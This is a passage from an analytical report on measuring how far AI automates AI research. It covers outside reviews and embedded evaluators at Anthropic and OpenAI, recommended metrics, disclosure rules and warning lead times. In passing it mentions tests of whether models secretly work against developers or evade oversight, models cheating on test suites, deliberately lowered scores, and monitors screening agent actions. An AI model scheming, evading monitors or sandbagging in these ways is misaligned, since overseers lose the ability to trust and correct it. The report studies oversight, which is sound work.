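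METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could veto the whole review or remove sensitive information from it, though METR could say if anything had been removed. Anthropic used neither power. METR agreed to the veto power because the process was still a pilot, but wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

A veto makes favourable reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether the company has blocked unfavourable ones. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had not been published, outsiders could at least have asked why.

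METR also sent Anthropic its criticisms before publication, first as a list of disagreements on 25 March and then as a draft on 14 April. By 27 April it had written two versions, one about the report as it stood and another that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. The second version left out one significant issue and one minor one. METR published both in May, with an appendix explaining the differences (METR, 2026). The second version alone would have described the corrected report more accurately, but readers would not have known about the two issues METR had caught.

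The process took nine weeks from start to publication. By then people had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and the review did not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Checking a company's figures can therefore add as much delay as collecting them does.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

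CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety of AI models.

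The table compares four arrangements. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Unpublished documents and written answers | Redactions and a veto |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Six people with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
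| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow investigation | SecureBio needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's new terms at Anthropic are clearly better than the old ones. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, although customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remain off limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated version of the same story, reports that METR said its report would describe the limits of its work. But even without a veto, redactions can remove a lot. METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was going in October without most of the evidence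 it had found most informative.

OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. OpenAI staff must pre-approve the employees Apollo may talk to, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

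Slack access is especially important for measuring research automation. An assessor who sees only code and agent logs would have trouble checking an index like Anthropic's, because those records would omit most of the work people did without AI.

OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. According to terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can use such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Readers can then learn that some evidence is missing, though they still can't check it.

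Critics disagree about how much this is worth. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and discloses that its parent organization has sued OpenAI. It points out that OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted access, including to training code, comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

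The topics of the assessments limit what they can show about research speed more than the terms do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these assignments includes checking how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research, although METR has assessed AI's effect on research speed at Anthropic.

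Even with good access, evaluators may not have enough time to use it. When three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, they first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A team that checked a research index this way could repeat the errors of AI-made ratings instead of catching them.

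The companies choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants more work may avoid offending the company it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out the most obvious conflicts, but Accenture, another of Anthropic's partners, still has a commercial interest in AI's reputation because it helps businesses adopt AI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has rules on cool-off periods, disclosing conflicts and settling disputes.

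*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a measurement of research speed, because the company has nothing to repair before readers see the figure. A short period to correct factual mistakes would be enough.

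### What GovAI recommends

Chan and colleagues advise companies, governments and independent organizations to focus on metrics that have had relatively little attention. Their advice covers eleven of the fourteen metrics, all except tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage, tests for misaligned behaviour, and the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of performance.

| Who | Task | Where to start |
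|---|---|---|
| Companies | Compare automation of safety research with that of capabilities research | Tests of AI on research tasks and staff surveys |
| Companies | Track effects on oversight | AI's role in major decisions, researchers' time and lists of actions AI may take without approval |
| Companies | Track the extent of automation | Number of researchers, use of computing and computing's share of research spending |
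| Governments | Set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry totals | AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, use of computing and computing's share of spending |
| Third parties | Make estimates from public sources | Use of computing and number of researchers |
| Third parties | Build tools and design surveys | Time-tracking software and surveys on productivity and major decisions |

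They leave the harder work for later. Randomized trials would also help compare safety research with capabilities research, but they take much more effort than surveys. Tracking defects in AI-generated work is the most demanding of the oversight measures, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect.

Chan and colleagues also rate how sensitive each metric is. They rate staff surveys low because the answers are subjective and competitors would learn little from them. The share of spending that goes to computing is moderately sensitive. Details of how a company uses its computing and of AI's role in major decisions are highly sensitive, since they reveal the company's resources and strategy. This is a problem for the public because the figures a company can most comfortably publish include some of the weakest evidence.

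A company could also hire an outside organization to collect data using a standard method, as Chan and colleagues suggest for staff surveys. The company would then no longer choose the questions or decide which answers to challenge. An audit addresses a different problem, because it usually begins after those choices have been made.

### Confidential reports or published figures?

If a company reports a figure only to a government office, it can't use the figure in advertising or compete with rivals over it. Confidentiality should therefore weaken the incentive to exaggerate and so reduce the target effect. But the benefit is probably modest, since AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to speed up their research. A better argument for confidentiality is that companies may otherwise refuse to hand over detailed computing records.

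Companies still have an incentive to underreport when their reports are confidential. That incentive may even be stronger, since the office that receives the report may have the power to restrict the company. A confidential report therefore needs an independent check even more than a published figure does.

Publication gives many people a chance to find mistakes. Kwa and Rush could argue over Anthropic's eightfold rise in code because Anthropic had published the number and explained roughly how it was calculated. Outsiders could not examine Anthropic's judgement on its doubling threshold in the same way because the method was secret.

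Industry totals are a compromise, but they can still reveal information about individual companies. If three companies report their combined computing for internal agents, each can subtract its own share and learn the sum of the other two. Averages can also hide a large increase at one company. If five companies each have a speedup of 1.2 and one of them then reaches 2.2, the average rises only to 1.4. A government could also publish the highest figure without naming the company, although competitors might guess which one it was.

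Companies could also publish their methods in full and keep only the sensitive inputs confidential. An embedded evaluator would confirm that the company had followed its method and state whether the withheld evidence strengthened or weakened the conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but they could examine the definitions, where many disputes about these measures begin.

### What laws and agreements require

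California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to addressing this subject. In a passage quoted by Chan and colleagues, it requires a large developer to describe how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model evades oversight. The passage does not require the developer to report how much of its research AI does or how much faster that research has become.

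The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing used to train the models it covers, according to Chan and colleagues. Many leading companies had stopped publishing this information in 2024. Disclosure helps outsiders follow the growth of training runs, but training totals do not show how much computing a company's research agents use.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic describes the commitment as working with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes it as accepting independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description includes measuring research automation. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, but none of the assessments covers the speed of its research.

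## Early warning against resistance to optimization

Early warning and resistance to optimization seem to conflict. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To warn early, a measure has to give readings that are frequent, cheap and quick.
2. If readings are frequent, cheap and quick, developers can easily train a model on them or use them to choose among models.
3. The measures that warn earliest are therefore the easiest to optimize.

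This argument fits public benchmarks and randomized trials well, since benchmarks are quick to run and easy to train on, while trials are slow and hard to train on. It fits most other measures less well, because each of its premises is only partly true.

### Are quick readings enough?

How early a warning comes also depends on what the measure records. CSET distinguishes leading indicators from trailing ones. Benchmarks can lead because a model has an ability before a company's staff use it, while figures on staff use trail because they record what has already happened. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI, the doubling took ten months. A benchmark result several months old might have given more warning there than the previous day's code count.

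Some figures would lag behind the changes they are meant to track, even if a company published them daily. CSET gives employment as an example. If AI took over research quickly, a company could sideline its researchers well before it changed whom it hired or fired.

The work needed to run a trial is a smaller obstacle than the argument implies. A trial of about fifty tasks could detect a doubling of uplift, and at two hours per task it would take only a hundred hours of work. Much of the delay probably comes from recruiting developers, waiting for reviews of their code and analysing the results. A permanent panel of developers who completed a few dozen tasks every month could avoid some of this delay, if enough developers agreed to do part of their work without AI.

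### Frequent readings that are hard to train on

A developer needs scores for a vast number of attempts to train a model on a measure, and a score for each candidate before release to choose among models. A benchmark can provide these scores within hours, but Anthropic's automation index gives only one figure for the whole company over a month. To pick the best of ten candidates by their effect on the index, Anthropic's staff would have to work with each one for a month.

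Yet updating the index should take little work, since companies collect much of the raw data anyway. At Anthropic, according to Mint, a monitor checks every agent action before the agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. A company that already processes records on this scale can rate a sample of them each month with little extra effort.

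A benchmark is easy to optimize because a program can score one model's attempts in private, as often as the developer likes. How often anyone publishes the results matters much less. Developers can't use most company records this way, although they could train on the success rates of individual agent sessions.

A company's records have a different weakness, because the company decides what to count. Outsiders who rely on an index of these records instead of a benchmark have less reason to worry that a model was trained to score well, but they have to trust the company more.

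### Failures unrelated to optimization

Trials are hard to optimize for through training, but METR's repeat trial failed to give a clear answer because many developers refused to work without AI or held back tasks. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR expects this problem to grow as the tools improve and developers' expectations rise.

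Tests can also stop being useful without anyone training on them. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Even if all of that improvement was real, the benchmark can no longer measure further progress.

In both cases, the measure fails because AI has become more useful, which is what it was meant to detect.

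### How much time a warning leaves

*Lead time* is the time between publishing a warning and the event it warns of. Suppose researcher uplift starts at 1.5 and doubles every year, and the danger point is an uplift of 3.5, at which AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Kwa's formula. Uplift reaches 2 after about 5 months and 3.5 after 14.7 months. If researchers detect an uplift of 2 and publish the result six months later, 3.7 months remain to act. If they publish after one month, 8.7 months remain.

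The general formula is:

lead time = doubling time × log₂(danger level / warning level) − reporting lag

The formula for warning time does not include the starting level. With a danger level of 3.5 and a warning level of 2, the base-2 logarithm of their ratio is about 0.81, so if the level doubles every year, the warning time is 9.7 months minus the lag. The table also covers faster growth and an inaccurate measure.

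| Uplift doubles every | Accuracy of the measure | Reporting lag | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Accurate | 6 months | 3.7 months |
| 12 months | Accurate | 1 month | 8.7 months |
| 12 months | Reads a quarter too low | 1 month | 3.7 months |
| 6 months | Accurate | 6 months | None; the warning comes 1.2 months too late |
| 6 months | Accurate | 1 month | 3.8 months |

A measure that understates uplift by a quarter doesn't show an uplift of 2 until month 10, when the true figure is 2.67. This delays the warning by five months. A quick figure from a company that has reason to play down its progress may therefore give no earlier warning than a slow, accurate trial.

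Exaggeration has the opposite effect. It brings the alarm forward, but it also causes false alarms, and people may stop responding to them.

Infrequent readings can also delay the warning. If researchers measured uplift only in months 0 and 12 and took six months to publish, the first result above 2 would appear in month 18, more than three months after the danger point. An outside review as long as METR's nine-week review of Anthropic's February report would cut the 8.7 months to about 6.6, unless the company published its figure first and had it checked afterwards.

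### The measures compared

The costs in the table assume existing access to the data or the participants. Where possible, the reporting lags come from actual publications. For example, Anthropic published its figures on computing for one week in July about two months later. The last two columns give rough judgements of how exposed each measure is to score corruption and to the target effect.

| Measure | What it measures | Cost | Reporting lag | Score corruption | Target effect |
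|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | A model's skill at published tasks | Low per run | Same day | High | High |
| Private test suites | A model's skill at hidden tasks | Low per run, high to write | Days to weeks | Medium | High |
| Randomized trials | Researcher uplift on sampled tasks | High | 4 to 6 months | Low | Low |
| Staff surveys | Researcher uplift as staff see it | Low | 1 to 2 months | High | Low |
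| Code counts | Amount of code, or AI's share of it | Very low | Weeks | High | Medium |
| Automation indices and usage logs | Extent of automation | Low | About a month | Medium | Medium |
| Experiment counts | Amount of experimental work | Low | About a month | High | Medium |
| Computing and spending records | Inputs to research | Low | About 2 months | Low for totals, medium for breakdowns | Low |
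| Slope of a capability index | Pace of AI progress | Low once scores exist | About 6 months | Medium | High |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Fall in the computing needed for a given result | Medium to high | Months to years | Medium | Medium |

Private suites keep the answers secret, but developers can train on similar tasks and models can cheat during the test, so the risk of score corruption is medium. The target effect remains high because developers still know which skills the suite rewards. The slope of a capability index has the same problem because it is calculated from test scores.

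Staff surveys get a high rating for score corruption because the company controls the questions and decides which answers to challenge, even though a developer could hardly train a model to do well on surveys.

Trials get low ratings in the table, which rates only distortions that come from people aiming at the measure. A company could improve its researchers' tools to get a better result, which is a target effect, but it already has strong commercial reasons to do that. Trials can also be badly wrong because of selection effects, as METR's repeat trial probably was, but the table doesn't rate those.

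The most debatable rating is the medium one for the target effect of automation indices. A company can raise its index by handing work to AI, even if its research gets no faster. Anthropic thinks other AI companies could publish comparable figures regularly, according to Business Today. This would help outsiders follow the industry, but would also make it easy to rank companies by how much of their research AI leads. If customers or investors admired a high rank, companies might give AI work that people still do better, or supervise its work less. If governments treated a high rank as a danger sign, companies would have a reason to keep their figures low.

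### Combining fast and slow measures

Outsiders could use a benchmark or private test suite for the first warning, usage logs for a monthly measure, and occasional trials to calibrate the logs. The benchmark or test suite gives a result as soon as a new model is available. The logs then show whether staff are giving the model more of their work, and the trials show how much time that saves. A six-month-old trial result does not delay the warning, because it is used to correct the monthly figure.

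For the first alarm, CSET suggests tracking how quickly AI advances through four levels of research skill, from lowest to highest: software and hardware engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. The time AI takes to move from one level to the next may help predict when it will reach the highest. However, CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warns that there may be little data on them until shortly before AI can automate all of the research.

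The best way to combine the alarms depends on how much harm false alarms and missed warnings do. Suppose a suite and a set of logs each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in any month, and each detects a real acceleration 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, responding to either one catches 96% of accelerations but produces more than two false alarms a year. Waiting for both reduces false alarms to about one every eight years but catches only 64% of accelerations. A government could therefore respond in two stages, requesting more data after one alarm and considering restrictions only after both.

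The errors would probably not be independent. If a developer trained a model heavily on coding, its score on the suite and its share of the company's coding could both rise, even if something other than coding were limiting research. Combining the measures would then produce more false alarms than calculated here.

A trial that understates uplift, as METR's repeat trial probably did, would also make the corrected monthly figure too low. It would be safer to report the estimate from the logs as an upper limit and the trial's result as a lower limit. If those limits are 3 and 1.5, a warning level of 2 lies between them, and someone has to decide whether the upper limit is enough to justify action.

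Chan and colleagues give examples of metrics that are more informative together. Computing's share of research spending could rise because of larger training runs or more work by agents, and a breakdown of computing use helps distinguish the two. They would also be concerned if AI became more involved in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work increased, and less concerned if only one of these happened.

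METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 combined several measures and drew on deep access to the company. According to thezvi, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on agents and surveys of individual teams, and conducted about 15 interviews. Even so, its estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration was so uncertain that METR would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3.

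The published summary of METR's data lists no randomized trial. The interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling, but both may overestimate AI's help, a tendency METR had found in its 2025 trial, so they only weakly confirm each other. METR also changed its mind several times about what might hold back further progress as it got more detailed information. Someone who quickly read a few indicators might have stopped at one of METR's earlier conclusions.

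Such an assessment takes too long to do every month. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, quoted by ETV Bharat, says the process began earlier in the year, and METR published its report on 5 November. Six weeks before that, according to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. METR's deeper investigation gave outsiders a way to check that figure.

### When the combination becomes a target

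Any published combination of measures can also become a target. If a government announced that it would act when a suite score and a log index both crossed certain thresholds, a company could try to keep one of them from crossing. It might train its models to do worse on the suite, or redefine a few tasks so that the index stayed just below its threshold.

This reply is correct, but a combination of measures is still harder to distort than a single number. To hide an acceleration, a company would have to change test results, work records and trial results consistently. An embedded evaluator could pick a random month and compare the index with the original records, or ask why scores had jumped while the logs hadn't changed. The advantage is smaller if the company supplies all the data, because the same people could adjust every part.

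Keeping the formula secret would make it harder to optimize for, but outsiders couldn't check it or dispute a decision based on it. A compromise would be to publish the measures and how they work, but keep the dates of checks and the choice of sampled records secret until the checks are done.

The pressure to manipulate a measure also depends on what happens when it triggers a warning. A company has little reason to manipulate a reading that only leads to more questions, but a strong reason to manipulate one that leads to a pause in training. Readings need more independent checks when a warning has more serious consequences, though even perfect checks would not remove the effect of making the measure a target.

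Chan and colleagues expect that any set of metrics will need updating as people learn which effects matter most. Replacing metrics would also undo some of companies' work optimizing the old ones, but it would make trends harder to follow. CSET warns that if a law fixed the list of indicators, outdated ones would be hard to change, and that strict disclosure rules could give company lawyers more say over information that companies now share informally with governments.

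### Experts who read the same evidence differently

In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society, which it summarized in a January 2026 report. The participants agreed that better indicators would be highly valuable, and CSET marked the ones that seemed especially valuable and the ones that seemed especially feasible to collect. It marked benchmarks for engineering and for conducting experiments as especially feasible, but it didn't mark any benchmark specific to AI research as especially valuable.

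Three indicators got both marks: the length of tasks AI can complete, direct measurements of research progress, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. CSET included researchers' impressions but acknowledged that they can mislead. The impressions can also reveal details that a number would leave out, such as which parts of the work still need a person.

The participants disagreed about what the evidence would mean. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, or slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in important areas. CSET found that both groups could explain away evidence against their view. If a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expect slow progress may see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame the software around the model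 and predict that better tools will fix the problem.

Evidence of rapid automation, such as a high reading on an automation index, is also compatible with different expectations about progress. People who expect fast progress think each automated task frees effort for automating the next one. People who expect slow progress may argue that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and that faster work on those only brings researchers sooner to the tasks AI can't do. CSET describes a third possibility, in which research speeds up greatly but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

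According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the report on its findings at Anthropic led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. But METR's conclusion concerned well-specified tasks, which people who expect slow progress think AI will automate first. Those people could accept the whole finding and still expect progress to level off.

Recorded forecasts would make such disagreements easier to judge. People who expect a plateau could name the tasks they think AI won't be able to lead by a given date, and people who expect an acceleration could say how fast a capability index should be rising by then. A wrong forecast might not settle the argument, but it would be harder to explain away than a result nobody had made a forecast about.

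Experts also disagree about how much time would remain after AI had automated its own research. Some of CSET's participants thought such systems would soon succeed at many other kinds of work. Others expected them to need costly data collection and slow trial and error in each new field, which could give governments more time to respond. If the second group is right, the danger point in the lead-time example would come after uplift reaches 3.5, and even a measure with a six-month reporting lag might give warning in time.
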